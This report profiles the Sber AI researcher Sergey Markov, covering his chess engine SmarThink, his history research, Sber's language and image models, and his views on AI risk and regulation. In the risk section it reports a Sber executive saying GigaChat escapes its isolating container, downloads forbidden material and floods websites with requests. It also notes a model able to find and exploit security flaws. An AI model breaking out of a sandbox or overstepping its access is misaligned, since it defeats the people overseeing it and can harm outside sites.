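# Sergey Markov's Telegram channel on the history, progress and risks of AI

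## Who is Sergey Markov, and what does he publish?

Sergey Markov (Сергей Марков) is a Russian computer scientist who heads a machine learning research department at Sber, Russia's largest bank. He wrote "Охота на электроовец" ("Hunting Electric Sheep", 2023), a history of artificial intelligence whose title plays on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*. He also runs a Russian-language channel about AI on the messaging service Telegram, where a channel's owner posts and its subscribers read. The political scientist Sergei Markov, a former member of the Russian parliament, is a different person.

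The AI researcher's name is spelled several ways in Latin letters. Chess programmers know him as Sergei Markoff, while his scientific papers use Sergey Markov. According to Chess Programming Wiki, an online encyclopedia of computer chess, the spellings are equally valid renderings of the same Cyrillic. A search under only one spelling will miss a good part of his career.

### Chess programming

Markov was a chess programmer long before he worked on language models. By September 2002 he was discussing his program SmarThink on a chess programmers' forum, and he was still updating it in January 2018, when he released version 1.98. SmarThink won the Russian computer chess championship in 2004 and the championship of the CIS, the association of former Soviet republics, in 2005, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *SmarThink*. In 2008 it came third in the CIS event, behind WildCat and Strelka.

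SmarThink is a chess engine, a program that chooses moves and relies on other software to display the board. Like most engines of its time, it works by searching through possible moves and replies to a certain depth. It scores the position at the end of each line, then works back from those scores to find the move with the best outcome against the strongest replies. The number of lines grows very quickly with depth, so much of the skill in writing an engine is in finding ways to skip most of them. SmarThink uses principal variation search, which examines the most promising move in full and gives every other move a quick test to check only whether it is better. It also uses aspiration windows, which limit the search to scores close to the one from the previous, shallower search. If the new score falls outside that range, the engine searches again.

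Any search of this kind has to stop somewhere, which causes a well-known error that programmers call the horizon problem. For example, an engine that searches six half-moves ahead may find that it loses a bishop on the sixth. If it first makes a pointless pawn sacrifice that the opponent has to answer, the loss of the bishop moves to the eighth half-move, beyond the depth of the search, and the engine scores the position as if the bishop were safe.

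In October 2003 Markov proposed a remedy on the forum, under the name "same threat extension". The engine checks what the opponent would do if the side to move passed. If the opponent's best move is the same threat that was there two half-moves earlier, the move in between has probably only delayed the threat, so the engine searches that line more deeply. Chess programmers now call the technique the Botvinnik-Markoff extension.

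The other half of that name comes from Mikhail Botvinnik, the Soviet world champion and electrical engineer, who spent much of his later life trying to build a program that would choose moves the way a master does. Markov adopted some of his ideas, including trajectory analysis, which concentrates on the paths by which a piece could reach a target. SmarThink used a lot of this kind of chess knowledge to guide its search. Its late versions also benefited considerably from automated tuning, in which a computer adjusts the numbers in the scoring formula and keeps the settings that work. This is small-scale machine learning, so Markov had some experience with his later field before he entered it.

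He also wrote about the history of the subject on the same forum. In June 2019 he posted about "the mystery of Alex Bernstein", the IBM programmer whose team wrote one of the first complete chess programs in the 1950s. On the same day he posted about a little-known "paper machine" for chess by Gunter Schliebs, a set of rules that a person carries out by hand because no computer is available. These posts came four years before "Hunting Electric Sheep" and, judging by their titles, probably belong to the same line of research.

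### His work at Sber

An older version of Markov's entry in the chess encyclopedia lists him as the owner of Genesis, a software venture. A later version describes him as the leader of a Sberbank group that developed AI systems for the bank, especially in speech technology. By 2021 he was head of the experimental machine learning systems department at SberDevices, according to *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*, the software company Serokell's interview with him about an image generator his colleagues had just released.

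Sberbank's *Machine Learning R&D Department* names Markov as the department's managing director. The only date on the page is a copyright line running to 2026, and such lines often update automatically, so the page is good but not conclusive evidence that he still holds the post. The department works on language, computer vision, speech synthesis, augmented reality and generative art. Its results go into Sber's products, and it also shares them at conferences, in scientific articles and as open-source code.

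Sber is the brand name of Sberbank. The Russian software association RUSSOFT calls it a "state-controlled financial and digital giant" in *Russian writer and neural network team up to compose 24 short stories*. The bank set up SberDevices as its consumer technology division. TechRadar's *One of the world's largest banks is taking on Apple and Amazon* covered the launch, which included a smart display with a virtual assistant and a box that turns any television into a smart one. SberDevices is also known as SaluteDevices. www1.ru's *"Sber" switches to laptops of its own production* (2023) uses both names for the company in a story about laptops it supplied to the bank from China.

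The products most relevant to Markov are the language models. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text and answer questions. Markov and twelve co-authors wrote *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023), which presents 13 of Sber's earlier models. Sber built them because hardly anyone had made such models specifically for Russian. Some are suited to classifying text and some to turning one text into another. The best known, ruGPT-3, writes by continuing whatever text it receives. It produced stories in the manner of the writer Pavel Pepperstein for the joint book that RUSSOFT described. Pepperstein said he liked the machine's stories but saw no resemblance to his own.

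The company's later line of models is GigaChat. *GigaChat Family* (2025), by a team at SaluteDevices, describes models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, so a large model needs less computation to run. The team offered its strongest models as a service and released three others openly. Sber has since moved into robotics. In October 2026 it presented GreenWAM, a model that produces commands for robots and predicts changes in their surroundings, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил модель GreenWAM, которая управляет роботами и предсказывает изменения окружающего мира* (2026).

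Markov's name appears on other research too, though some of it may not be his. dblp, a database of computer science papers, lists him as a co-author of a 2022 report on ruCLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a caption. It also lists a 2021 study of silent speech, in which a neural network used brain signals to identify which of nine words a person had in mind, with 85% accuracy. A 2020 paper on spotting faults in software logs, with several Korean co-authors, is on the same list but could easily be the work of yet another Sergey Markov.

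### A commentator with a stake

Markov is paid by the industry he comments on. In the Serokell interview, he says "we" almost throughout and mostly means Sber, so it is hard to separate his views from the company's. He calls open source essential for scientific progress because other people can reproduce the results, find the errors and fix them. Many academics with no commercial interest would agree, but the policy also benefits Sber. Markov mentions that an outside programmer sent in a change that made some of the models run up to ten times faster, and Sber adopted it. He adds that the models are free to use, while companies that run them on Sber's cloud pay for the computing time.

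He may still be right about open source, but a reader who wants to know whether open release benefits anyone besides Sber should look for support from people who don't work there.

The same caution applies more strongly to what he says about the dangers of AI. Sber would lose money and position if a government decided that large models were too risky to train or to give away. His reassurances therefore deserve more scrutiny than those of someone without a stake, and a warning from him would count for more because it would go against his employer's interest. Because Sber is a state-controlled bank, he also has obvious reasons to be careful about some subjects, such as the state's own use of AI, and readers can't easily tell whether he is avoiding a topic or isn't interested in it. This is an inference from his position, not evidence that Sber tells him what to write.

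Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, raise a more technical conflict of interest. Markov is listed last among the twenty authors on MERA, a 2024 test of language models in Russian, and a company that builds models has an interest in what earns a high score on such tests. The follow-up eases this concern somewhat. In *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures*, Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at Sber, extended MERA to images, sound and video, and they thank a Sergei Markov for help. The top model in their main results table is Qwen3-Omni, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the table includes no Sber models.

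Even there, the ranking depends heavily on the formula. The total score is a model's average quality on the tasks it attempted, multiplied by the share of the benchmark it attempted. Qwen3-Omni scored 0.563 on quality and covered 0.889 of the benchmark, for a total of 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.478 on quality but attempted only the image tasks, a third of the benchmark, so its total was 0.159. The formula benefits developers whose models handle images, sound and video more than those whose models handle only images. Chervyakov and colleagues state the rule and publish the two parts separately, so anyone can redo the ranking.

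But the job also gives Markov knowledge that most commentators lack, because he writes about building large models from experience. He has had to find the data, the computing time and the people. He told Serokell that building a team of machine learning specialists in Russia is "quite an uphill climb", and he named Google, DeepMind, Facebook's research group and OpenAI as the teams that Sber wanted to work alongside as an equal.

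### The channel, the book and the interviews

None of the channel's posts would open, and no source confirms its exact title, address or start date, so this account of Markov's views rests on his book, talks and interviews.

The loss matters mostly because the other sources may be out of date. The Serokell interview dates from 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and "Hunting Electric Sheep" came out in 2023. In November 2026 Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said that AI had made progress that year of a kind not seen in the previous three, according to RIA Novosti's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026). Gref has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is even roughly right, a lot has happened since Markov finished his book, and Markov may have changed his mind about some of it. A writer can respond to a new model on Telegram the day it appears, but can't update a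 printed history until a new edition. Opinions from the book or the interview are therefore best read with their dates in mind.

The formats also differ in whom he speaks for. In the 2021 interview, he answered questions about a company product as a head of department. The scientific papers are group work, so readers can't tell which sentences are his. He is the only named author of "Hunting Electric Sheep", so the book is the better source for his own opinions, as opposed to Sber's.

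## What does Markov say about the history and progress of AI?

Markov did some of the research for "Hunting Electric Sheep" in public. In June 2019 he told another member of the chess programmers' forum that he had started researching early chess programs because he was writing a partly historical book about AI. The threads he opened that month are working notes. He may have answered some of the questions differently in the book, so the threads are better evidence of how he researches history than of his final conclusions.

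### Alex Bernstein at Dartmouth

Markov takes it as well known that the 1957 program by Bernstein's IBM team was the first fully working chess program. He found almost nothing about Bernstein himself, not even a year of birth. Two books call Bernstein a US intercollegiate champion, but other sources Markov checked did not support this, and he wondered whether someone had confused the IBM Bernstein with a Sidney Norman Bernstein.

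He also presented two accounts of Bernstein's visit to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the summer meeting that gave AI its name. In one, Bernstein beat the organiser, John McCarthy, at chess while playing blindfold, and learned only later that the researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had independently reached some of the same ideas about chess programs. In the other, McCarthy's own recollection, Bernstein presented his unfinished program and McCarthy responded by inventing a better search method and recommending it to him, but Bernstein "was unconvinced".

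The better way was alpha-beta pruning, which became a standard part of chess engines. Suppose a program has already found a move that keeps the game level. It starts on another move and sees that one of the opponent's replies wins a knight. It can drop that move without checking the other replies, because the opponent can always choose the one that wins the knight. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a search four half-moves deep ends in 810,000 positions. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning cuts the number it has to score to 1,799.

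If McCarthy remembered correctly, one of the most useful ideas in the field came up as a comment on someone else's talk, and the person with the most immediate use for it turned it down. But the text Markov cites dates from 2006, fifty years after the meeting, and the story makes McCarthy look good. Markov didn't try to reconcile the two accounts and suggested writing to IBM.

### A German paper machine

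His bigger find was a chess "paper machine" that Günter Schliebs had published in a German journal in 1953. Markov described it, writing as Markoff, in *Widely unknown pioneering chess "paper machine" by Gunter Sсhliebs*. According to Markov, Soviet books mentioned the machine repeatedly, especially those by the computing pioneer Anatoly Kitov, but Western sources never did.

At first Markov knew the paper only through Kitov. According to Kitov, Schliebs scored a position by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a knight or bishop and 1 for a pawn, then deducting 0.5 for a backward pawn, 0.4 for an isolated one and 0.3 for doubled pawns. A forum member asked when somebody would turn this into a program people could play against. Markov replied that it would take a few minutes, starting from an existing reconstruction of a program by the American mathematician Claude Shannon,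 but that he wanted to see the original paper first. Five days later he had a copy and posted it.

Waiting was the right decision. Gerd Isenberg, another member, compared the paper with Shannon's earlier article on computer chess and found the same scoring formula in both. With one letter for each difference between the two sides, its main terms are:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3m + p − 0.5w + 0.1v

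Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's: k for kings, q for queens, r for rooks, m for bishops and knights together, p for pawns, w for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and v for legal moves. If White has an extra knight but two pawns fewer, one more isolated pawn and six more legal moves, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1 in White's favour. Each of the three pawn weaknesses subtracts 0.5 in the original, not 0.4 or 0.3 as Kitov has it, so a program built from Kitov's figures would have been wrong.

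A member writing as "syzygy" went further and showed that whole passages follow Shannon closely, and that Schliebs makes mistakes where he departs from him. For example, a pawn may capture another *en passant* only on the move right after that pawn advances two squares, so a program needs to know the last move. Schliebs had the program record which pawns had already advanced one square, which doesn't show whether the capture is allowed.

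Schliebs cited Shannon, and one reader was impressed that a 1953 paper already mentioned automated tuning. Still, "pioneering" in the thread's title seems too generous. The paper is good evidence of what Soviet computer scientists were reading in the 1950s, but it does little to show that anyone in Germany had independently invented a chess program.

### Soviet chess programs

Isenberg then asked what Markov knew about early Soviet programs, particularly one linked to the mathematician Mikhail Shura-Bura. Markov had a single source, a 1961 article by V. Tumanov in the bulletin of the world championship rematch between Tal and Botvinnik. He suspected that the program had never existed separately. He thought a journalist might have garbled a report about the much better known program from Moscow's Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP). That program began a match against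 an American one in late 1966, and its successor, Kaissa, won the computer world championship in 1974.

He was probably wrong. Roman Zhukov, another forum member, quoted a passage from the same article in which Shura-Bura named two researchers, Zadykhailo and Smilga, who had helped write a special program. Zhukov also found a 1965 paper that Zadykhailo co-wrote about chess work done in 1961 and 1962. A footnote mentions that Georgy Adelson-Velsky, who co-wrote the ITEP program, had told a university seminar about similar experiments of his own. People working on the ITEP program would hardly have described him that way. Markov thanked Zhukov for the correction.

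The 1965 paper also makes Soviet computer chess look less impressive than Kaissa's title does, reporting that only small, isolated groups worked on chess machines, and only from time to time. Markov also mentioned two other programs. One, for the Soviet BESM computer, solved mates in two and three moves, and several sources credit it to Vladimir Kurochkin. The other, for mating with two bishops, was by a V. D. Kukushkin, of whom Markov found no trace.

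Markov's guess about Shura-Bura would have understated the Soviet contribution by removing a Soviet program from the record, though a Russian historian of AI might be tempted to inflate it. His advantage is that he reads the Soviet literature, which few Western historians of computer chess can do.

### Sber's account of language models

Markov has contributed to AI's recent progress as well as writing about its history. His department led SberDevices' part of the work on ruGPT-3, the Russian counterpart of OpenAI's GPT-3. When Sber released a version with 760 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) in 2020, it also published a short history of the field. The history is a company text and can't be taken as Markov's own opinion, but it explains how his team understood its work.

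Sber counted two revolutions in language processing in under ten years. One was the success of tools such as word2vec, which turn each word into a list of numbers. These tools learn from unlabelled text to give similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. The other began with attention, a mechanism that lets a network identify which other words in a passage are relevant to each word. Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks, which read a text one word after another. They then found that attention worked well without the recurrent part, and in 2017 a group at Google presented the resulting design, the transformer.

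GPT-3 is a very large transformer that only predicts the next token, usually a word or part of one. Sber explained that a good enough predictor can handle many tasks without separate training for each, because a reply continues a conversation and an answer follows a question. It only needs some examples in its context, the text it can take into account. GPT-3's context was 2,048 tokens.

The other half of Sber's explanation is computing power. The company estimated that the smallest GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, would take about six months to train on a single Nvidia V100, a professional graphics card. The largest, with 175 billion, would take almost 500 years. Sber's Christofari supercomputer had 1,200 of these cards. Six months divided by 1,200 is under four hours, which fits Sber's statement that the machine could train the smallest model in a few hours. The largest would have occupied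 the whole machine for about five months even if the work had been divided perfectly among the cards, which Sber considered impossible in practice.

So the company built much smaller models. The 760-million-parameter version was about 230 times smaller than the largest GPT-3. It learned from more than 600 gigabytes of text, including Russian literature, Wikipedia, news sites and computer code, with about nine times as much Russian as other languages. A later version, SberDevices' *rugpt3xl*, had 1.3 billion parameters and took around ten days to train on 256 graphics processors.

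Sber compared this to the return of the mainframe, the large shared computer of the 1960s, when an hour of machine time cost about as much as an operator earned in a month. Computers then became cheap and programmers' time became the main expense, until giant models made computing the larger expense again. Sber had just bought a supercomputer, so it had good reason to favor this comparison, but the arithmetic behind it is sound.

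### How ruDALL-E makes a picture

Markov gave a more personal account of such work to Serokell in late 2021. Early that year, OpenAI had presented DALL-E, a model that generates pictures from text, but had not released it. Sber and its partners built a Russian equivalent, ruDALL-E.

It starts by splitting the user's description into at most 128 tokens. A decoder, a transformer of the same general kind as ruGPT-3, then continues this text with a picture by predicting a grid of 32 by 32 cells, line by line. Predicting 1,024 cells is far easier than predicting the 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 image. A separate network, a VQ-GAN trained to compress pictures into such grids and restore them, then expands the grid to 256 by 256 pixels.

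The decoder chooses each cell partly at random, so the same description can produce good and bad pictures. ruDALL-E therefore generates several pictures with different randomness settings. The top-k setting limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely options, while top-p keeps just enough of the most likely options to reach a chosen total probability. ruCLIP then picks the picture that best fits the description, and a final network enlarges it to 1024 by 1024 pixels.

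The only two major changes to OpenAI's design that Markov listed were the enlarging step and Sber's own VQ-GAN, which was better at human faces. The achievement was mostly in scale and engineering. The team collected 120 million pairs of images and texts and trained two versions, with 12 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. Training took 24,256 GPU days, or about 66 years on a single graphics processor. That was more than nine times the computation time of rugpt3xl, and Markov said people considered it the largest computing project in Russia so far.

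Markov was open about the model's failures. The team checked its progress by asking the model for pictures of cats, and an early attempt at "a cat with a red ribbon" had three ears. When a picture needed text, as on a book cover, the model produced letter-like shapes that had little to do with the request. The team nicknamed them the "dallean" language, and Markov hoped that new decoder settings would fix the problem.

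### What open release adds

Markov also argues that open source speeds up research. He told Serokell that groups that don't take part in checking and improving each other's work risk falling behind. His example is the outside programmer's speed-up, which reached Sber in October 2021. Zmitrovich and colleagues classify ruGPT-3 as a decoder, and the part of ruDALL-E that draws the grid is also a decoder, so Sber could use the speed-up in both.

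The work on ruGPT-3 offers a better example, since the previous one only concerns how fast the models run. OpenAI had written that GPT-3 alternates two kinds of attention. Dense attention compares each token with every earlier one, about two million pairs for a full context, while sparse attention compares only a selection to save computation. OpenAI did not publish the exact order of the two, so anyone copying the design had to guess. Sber trained one 760-million-parameter model with alternating layers and another with dense layers throughout, partly because of the missing detail and partly to measure how much accuracy is lost in designs that use less computation.

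However, OpenAI's secrecy didn't delay other teams for long. A Chinese group soon released CogView, an open equivalent of DALL-E, and ruDALL-E followed later that year. Teams with a supercomputer needed only a published description to build their own model. Releasing the trained model probably matters more to people who could never have trained it themselves, like the developer Markov mentioned who adapted ruDALL-E to design sneakers.

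### The AI effect and his predictions

When asked about future plans, Markov brought up the AI effect, people's habit of no longer calling a task "intelligent" once a machine can do it. He expected multimodal models, which combine text with images or other kinds of data, to change how the public sees AI and push "the bar even higher".

Chess is the usual example of the AI effect, and Markov knew it well from his years on SmarThink. In 1958 Bernstein told *The New Yorker* that he had never lost to his program, but that once or twice it had played so well that it rattled him. Few people today would see intelligence in such a program. The AI effect can be unfair to researchers, who never get credit for what they have solved. But changing the standard for intelligence is sometimes reasonable. Many people once assumed that good chess required general intelligence. When a scoring formula and a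 very fast search turned out to be enough, they learned something about chess, and it made sense to look for intelligence elsewhere.

Markov also predicted in the interview that multimodal models would bring new benchmarks, new architectures and solutions to tasks that people had considered unsolvable. He gave no dates or numbers, so the prediction is too vague to score, but its general direction was right. Later examples include the multimodal version of MERA and Sber's robot model, GreenWAM. The prediction was not very daring, though, because OpenAI had already shown DALL-E when Markov gave the interview.

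ruGPT-3 and ruDALL-E are now history. GigaChat has taken their place as Sber's main line, under a less open policy than the one Markov praised in 2021. Outsiders can send questions to its strongest models, which Sber offers only as a service, but they can't repair or speed them up as the programmer did in October 2021.

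## What does Markov say about AI risk, and how far is he heard?

Markov worries more about faulty software in banks and airports than about machines escaping human control. His fullest account is in *Эпоха разумных систем*, an interview in the Belarusian science magazine Наука и инновации (December 2025). He said that AI carries real risks, but not the ones the public is afraid of. He also warned that regulators will slow AI down, a danger that rarely comes up in such discussions.

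### Bias and appeals

When Serokell asked him about ethics in 2021, Markov said that an image model carries any prejudices in its training data. He said ethical tests were standard for his team's open and internal models. He also described the model as a technology rather than a finished product, which leaves much of the responsibility with whoever builds the product. That is reasonable for a large company that can run its own tests, but a small developer has little hope of finding the prejudices in 120 million pictures and captions.

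In the 2025 interview he described how such prejudices affect people, citing Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab. She found that face analysis systems were accurate for light-skinned people but much less so for dark-skinned people, and less accurate for women than for men. Markov blamed an imbalance in the training examples. If such a system controls payments or airport check-in, he said, a large group of people will keep losing time and effort on things that others do easily.

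Another of his examples involves no machine learning. From the 1990s, a faulty computer system reported shortfalls at British Post Office branches, and workers had to cover them out of their own income. The company resisted an audit for years. Some workers lost their jobs, others went to prison, and there was at least one suicide. The case supports Markov's point well, because the fault became a disaster only when the company refused to check its software.

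Markov also imagined a bank that refuses someone a loan because of a mistyped date of birth. The customer can't inspect the system because it is a trade secret. He compared the effect on a person's life to that of a court verdict, but noted that a defendant can see the evidence, get a lawyer and argue back. He suggested making algorithms transparent, checking the data and perhaps creating a way to appeal automated decisions.

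He also wanted criteria that would rule out all errors, which nobody can deliver. A system that is right 99% of the time still gets 10,000 decisions in a million wrong. The appeals idea is more useful because it allows for mistakes. It also goes against Sber's interest, since banks would have to explain their decisions and reverse some.

### Jobs

Markov is much more relaxed about AI's effect on work. In the same interview he picked robotics as the field that AI would change most over the next three to five years, because of models that combine vision, language and physical action. When the interviewer asked whether this meant factories without people, he said no, because people would still set the tasks, watch the systems and correct the plans. The camera didn't end fine art, and he expects workers to move to more abstract tasks in the same way.

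But an occupation can survive while most of the people in it lose their jobs. If one person can supervise ten machines that used to need an operator each, nine operators have to find other work. Whether they can depends on how much production grows and what jobs open up elsewhere, and Markov gave no figures for either. *Sber says AI shift is moving towards autonomous agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that his colleague Andrey Belevtsev, at a Sber session in Shanghai in July 2026, predicted that people would become high-level supervisors of systems that need little human intervention. That fits Markov's claim that people will stay involved, but it gives no reason to think that many will be needed.

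Markov advises people to get good at learning new things. He thinks university degrees will lose much of their value only if universities don't change, and that bans alone won't settle how students should use AI. He recalled the maths teacher who told his generation that they wouldn't have a calculator in their pockets. The comparison with calculators is fair up to a point, but a student who has a language model write a whole essay may skip the thinking the essay was meant to teach.

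### Regulation

An effective appeals system would probably need binding rules, and Markov is suspicious of general ones. He argued that AI has too many different uses for one law to suit them all. He compared such a law to one on matrix multiplication, the arithmetic behind neural networks, though he admitted the comparison was loose.

Markov described four approaches to regulating AI, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The United States has no single law and relies on state laws and standards for particular fields. China has several narrower acts, which he reads as guidance with hardly any penalties beyond blocking services that don't fix their violations. Russia resembles the United States but gives a larger role to self-regulating bodies such as the AI Alliance, whose members promise to follow shared standards. Markov thinks such bodies could eventually issue licences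 for uses that need stricter control. The obvious worry is that the companies in the Alliance help write the rules they have to follow.

Markov dislikes the European Union's AI Act. He said that developers who met all its requirements would never produce a large language model, that Europe makes exceptions for its own developers such as Mistral, and that the law works mainly as a burden on foreign companies. He didn't name a requirement that would make such models impossible. The Act does do some of what he asks for. It treats the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions, which is roughly what the customer with the mistyped date of birth needs.

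A law can regulate decisions about people whatever arithmetic produces them, so the matrix comparison isn't a strong argument against a general law. Markov's better argument is that each field has its own problems, since a medical regulator knows far more about hospitals than a general AI office would. General-purpose models are harder to regulate this way, because the same model can end up in a hospital, a bank and a hacker's toolkit, and a regulator for one field sees only some of those uses.

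Markov compared the misuse of AI to that of Photoshop. He said the program would never have existed if the law had required its makers to prevent every illegal or offensive picture, and that people can draw such pictures with a pencil anyway. This comparison was more convincing when models did less for the user, since a pencil doesn't give anyone the skill to draw. Прокопьева, in *ИИ говорит "нет"*, a column for Radio Svoboda, described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. With suitable tools, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them on its own. Markov himself says that AI greatly amplifies people's intellectual abilities, which would include those of criminals.

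### The intelligence explosion

Markov is most dismissive of the intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until they are far beyond human control. It is one of the main routes to existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. In the 2025 interview he called the scenario slightly unscientific fiction and said it was impossible for objective reasons. He also said people shouldn't treat such forecasts lightly.

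He didn't list those reasons one by one, but he had just been discussing the limits on growth. More parameters don't help a model without enough data and training time. Power supply can't grow as fast as the computing budgets for large models. Digitised data also grows more slowly than computing power, so adding more of both will bring smaller and smaller gains. Physics also limits computing, and Markov cited Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, and Bremermann's limit on how fast a given mass can process information.

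Physical limits on computation are far too high to rule out an intelligence explosion. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on 20 watts, as Markov pointed out, and that much power could in principle erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Bremermann's limit is around 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of matter, while a modern AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. An intelligence explosion only requires enough intelligence to outmatch people, and the brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on very little power.

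Limits on energy and data are better arguments because developers will reach them much sooner. But Markov expects engineers to overcome the energy problem eventually, perhaps with brain-like chips that use a tiny fraction of the power. He also listed ways to get more out of existing data, including synthetic data and a better order of training examples. These are research problems, and an AI that is good at research could work on them, which is the feedback loop he rules out. Physical constraints could slow the loop, since experiments need computing time, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. So his evidence makes a decent case for slower self-improvement, but it doesn't show that an explosion is impossible.

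His certainty about what self-improving systems will never do is also a little odd, because in the same interview he declined to predict whether transformers would still be the dominant design in five years.

Markov returned to the data problem in Shanghai in July 2026. Mitchell reported him saying that the mismatch between computing budgets and data could force developers to rethink how they usually train models. He suggested continuous training, as well as recurrent designs that could adjust their reasoning time to the complexity and urgency of the task. Continuous training might ease the shortage, but it would make safety testing harder, because a model that keeps learning after it is tested may start to behave differently.

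People could also lose control of an AI system without any explosion. Anton Frolov, the Sberbank senior vice-president in charge of generative AI, said in October 2026 that stories about models outsmarting their creators had started as PR by American companies (Николаев, 2026, *В Сбербанке уверены, что в США преувеличивают степень выхода ИИ за рамки*). But he added that GigaChat does similar things, breaking out of the software container meant to isolate it, downloading things it shouldn't and flooding websites with requests. Frolov considers these problems manageable and treats them like any other software defect. This view is his, not Markov's, and may well be right for current models, but most software defects don't become better at getting around restrictions as the software improves.

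### Slowing AI down

Markov's case against slowing AI starts with the history of weapons. He said in the 2025 interview that nobody in the 19th century could have destroyed humanity, even with all the gunpowder in the world. Nuclear technology changed that in the mid-20th century, and biotechnology has since added another threat. People's ability to manage this power grows more slowly than the power itself. Biological evolution is too slow to help. Culture and institutions can close only part of the gap without better tools, and Markov thinks AI is the tool they need.

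He therefore accused people who discuss AI risk of leaving out half of the analysis. Risk management, he argued, means considering every scenario, including those in which society deliberately slows AI down and then lacks the intelligence to deal with a disaster. He called this a "collective lobotomy". He thought stopping technical progress would be both impossible and extremely dangerous, like braking hard at high speed.

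Markov is right that delay has drawbacks, and advocates of a pause should take them into account. But his nuclear example weakens his case, because by his own account checks and balances, controls and safety rules reduced the danger. The lobotomy comparison is also too strong, since a pause on training more powerful models would leave the existing ones in use. The comparison with a driver who shouldn't brake hard still allows for slowing down.

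The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose that more advanced AI would reduce the risk of other catastrophes by *r* each year, and that a pause of *T* years would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by *d*. For small risks, and leaving aside AI's other benefits, the pause makes people safer if

*d* > *r* × *T*

To illustrate, if *r* were 0.1 percentage points and the pause lasted five years, the pause would have to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.5 points. Markov offered no estimate of either risk, but he thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible, so he presumably considers *d* very small. Someone who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously can accept his argument about pandemics and nuclear war and still want a pause.

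### Other Russian voices

Many Russians share Markov's conclusion, though not always for his reasons. Denis Tulinov, who writes the Telegram channel "Vagus nerve", argued in a column for T-invariant that it makes no sense to stop training ChatGPT and similar models. The column's title, *Fear of the Stochastic Parrot*, refers to the idea that language models recombine text without understanding it. The title suggests a different emphasis from Markov's claim that humanity needs AI to survive its other inventions.

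Markov's views are also close to official opinion. Elvira Nabiullina, who heads Russia's central bank, considers overregulation the main AI risk at present, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). She wants the law to define general concepts and encourage Russian models, without detailed restrictions for now. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, doubts that AI will destroy humanity but thinks an AI system running a factory or transport hub could cause enormous damage, for example by making planes collide or destroying a nuclear power station. Говорит Москва's *Дмитрий Медведев назвал туманной перспективу гибели человечества от ИИ* also quotes him as saying that states should agree on principles for using AI, but that corporate greed makes this impossible.

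The nearest match to Markov's concern about everyday systems comes from a seminar at HSE University in Moscow. The university's *Why Badly Trained AI Is a Bigger Threat Than a Robot Uprising* describes a discussion with the researcher Aleksandr Khomyakov about badly trained AI in important fields and attempts to control people's lives with it. Markov said much less about such attempts in 2025, when his examples were mostly about companies and their customers or staff.

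More alarmed views also reach Russian readers. Alexey Turchin has written for years about global catastrophes, including those AI might cause. *Темная сторона ИИзации* (Белый, 2026), a column published in the newspaper Izvestia in September 2026, discussed scientists' fears of losing control of AI within five years. Russian commentators are therefore divided on AI risk, and Markov is not the only sceptic.

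### How large is his audience?

No subscriber or view counts were available for Markov's own channel, so the evidence of his reach is indirect. He founded a popular science website, XX2 ВЕК ("22nd Century"), and the 2025 interview ran to nine pages in a science magazine outside Russia. His Shanghai talk had an international audience, but Sber organised the session and several of its own executives were on the programme. This evidence suggests that he is a respected specialist, but there is little in it to suggest a mass following.

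"Hunting Electric Sheep" did not win the 2024 Enlightener Prize, a Russian award for popular science books whose organisers named the winners on 21 November 2024. This result is very weak evidence of how many people have read the book.

For comparison, Доктор GPT, a Russian Telegram channel about AI tools and trends, has about 237,000 subscribers. Its practical tips, such as a prompt that turns photographs into watercolours, probably appeal to a broader public than chess history or scaling limits would. General news channels are far bigger. The December 2024 figures below come from the analytics service TGStat, as reported in *Социальное конструирование медиаобраза феномена «искусственного интеллекта» в российских новостных Telegram-каналах* (Гончарова, Липатова and Напреенко, 2026). The last column is reach divided by subscribers.

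| Channel | Subscribers | Reach per post | Reach as a share of subscribers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Топор Live | 4.16 million | 816,700 | 20% |
| Прямой Эфир Новости | 3.61 million | 761,300 | 21% |
| РИА Новости | 3.39 million | 680,000 | 20% |
| Mash | 3.13 million | 1 million | 32% |

Mash had the fewest subscribers of the four but the widest reach, so subscriber counts alone are a poor measure of readership. The numbers may also have changed a lot since 2024, because Telegram now has a Russian rival, the messenger MAX. Medvedev posted his remarks about AI on MAX, and Izvestia links to its pages on both services. A channel that stays only on Telegram could lose readers to MAX.

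Гончарова and colleagues studied how these four channels portray AI. They downloaded the posts from 2024 and kept those that contained the Russian phrase for "artificial intelligence", about 50 per channel. They used software to count the words, group related ones and label the tone of the posts. They then read the passages themselves and judged whether each one made AI look good or bad.

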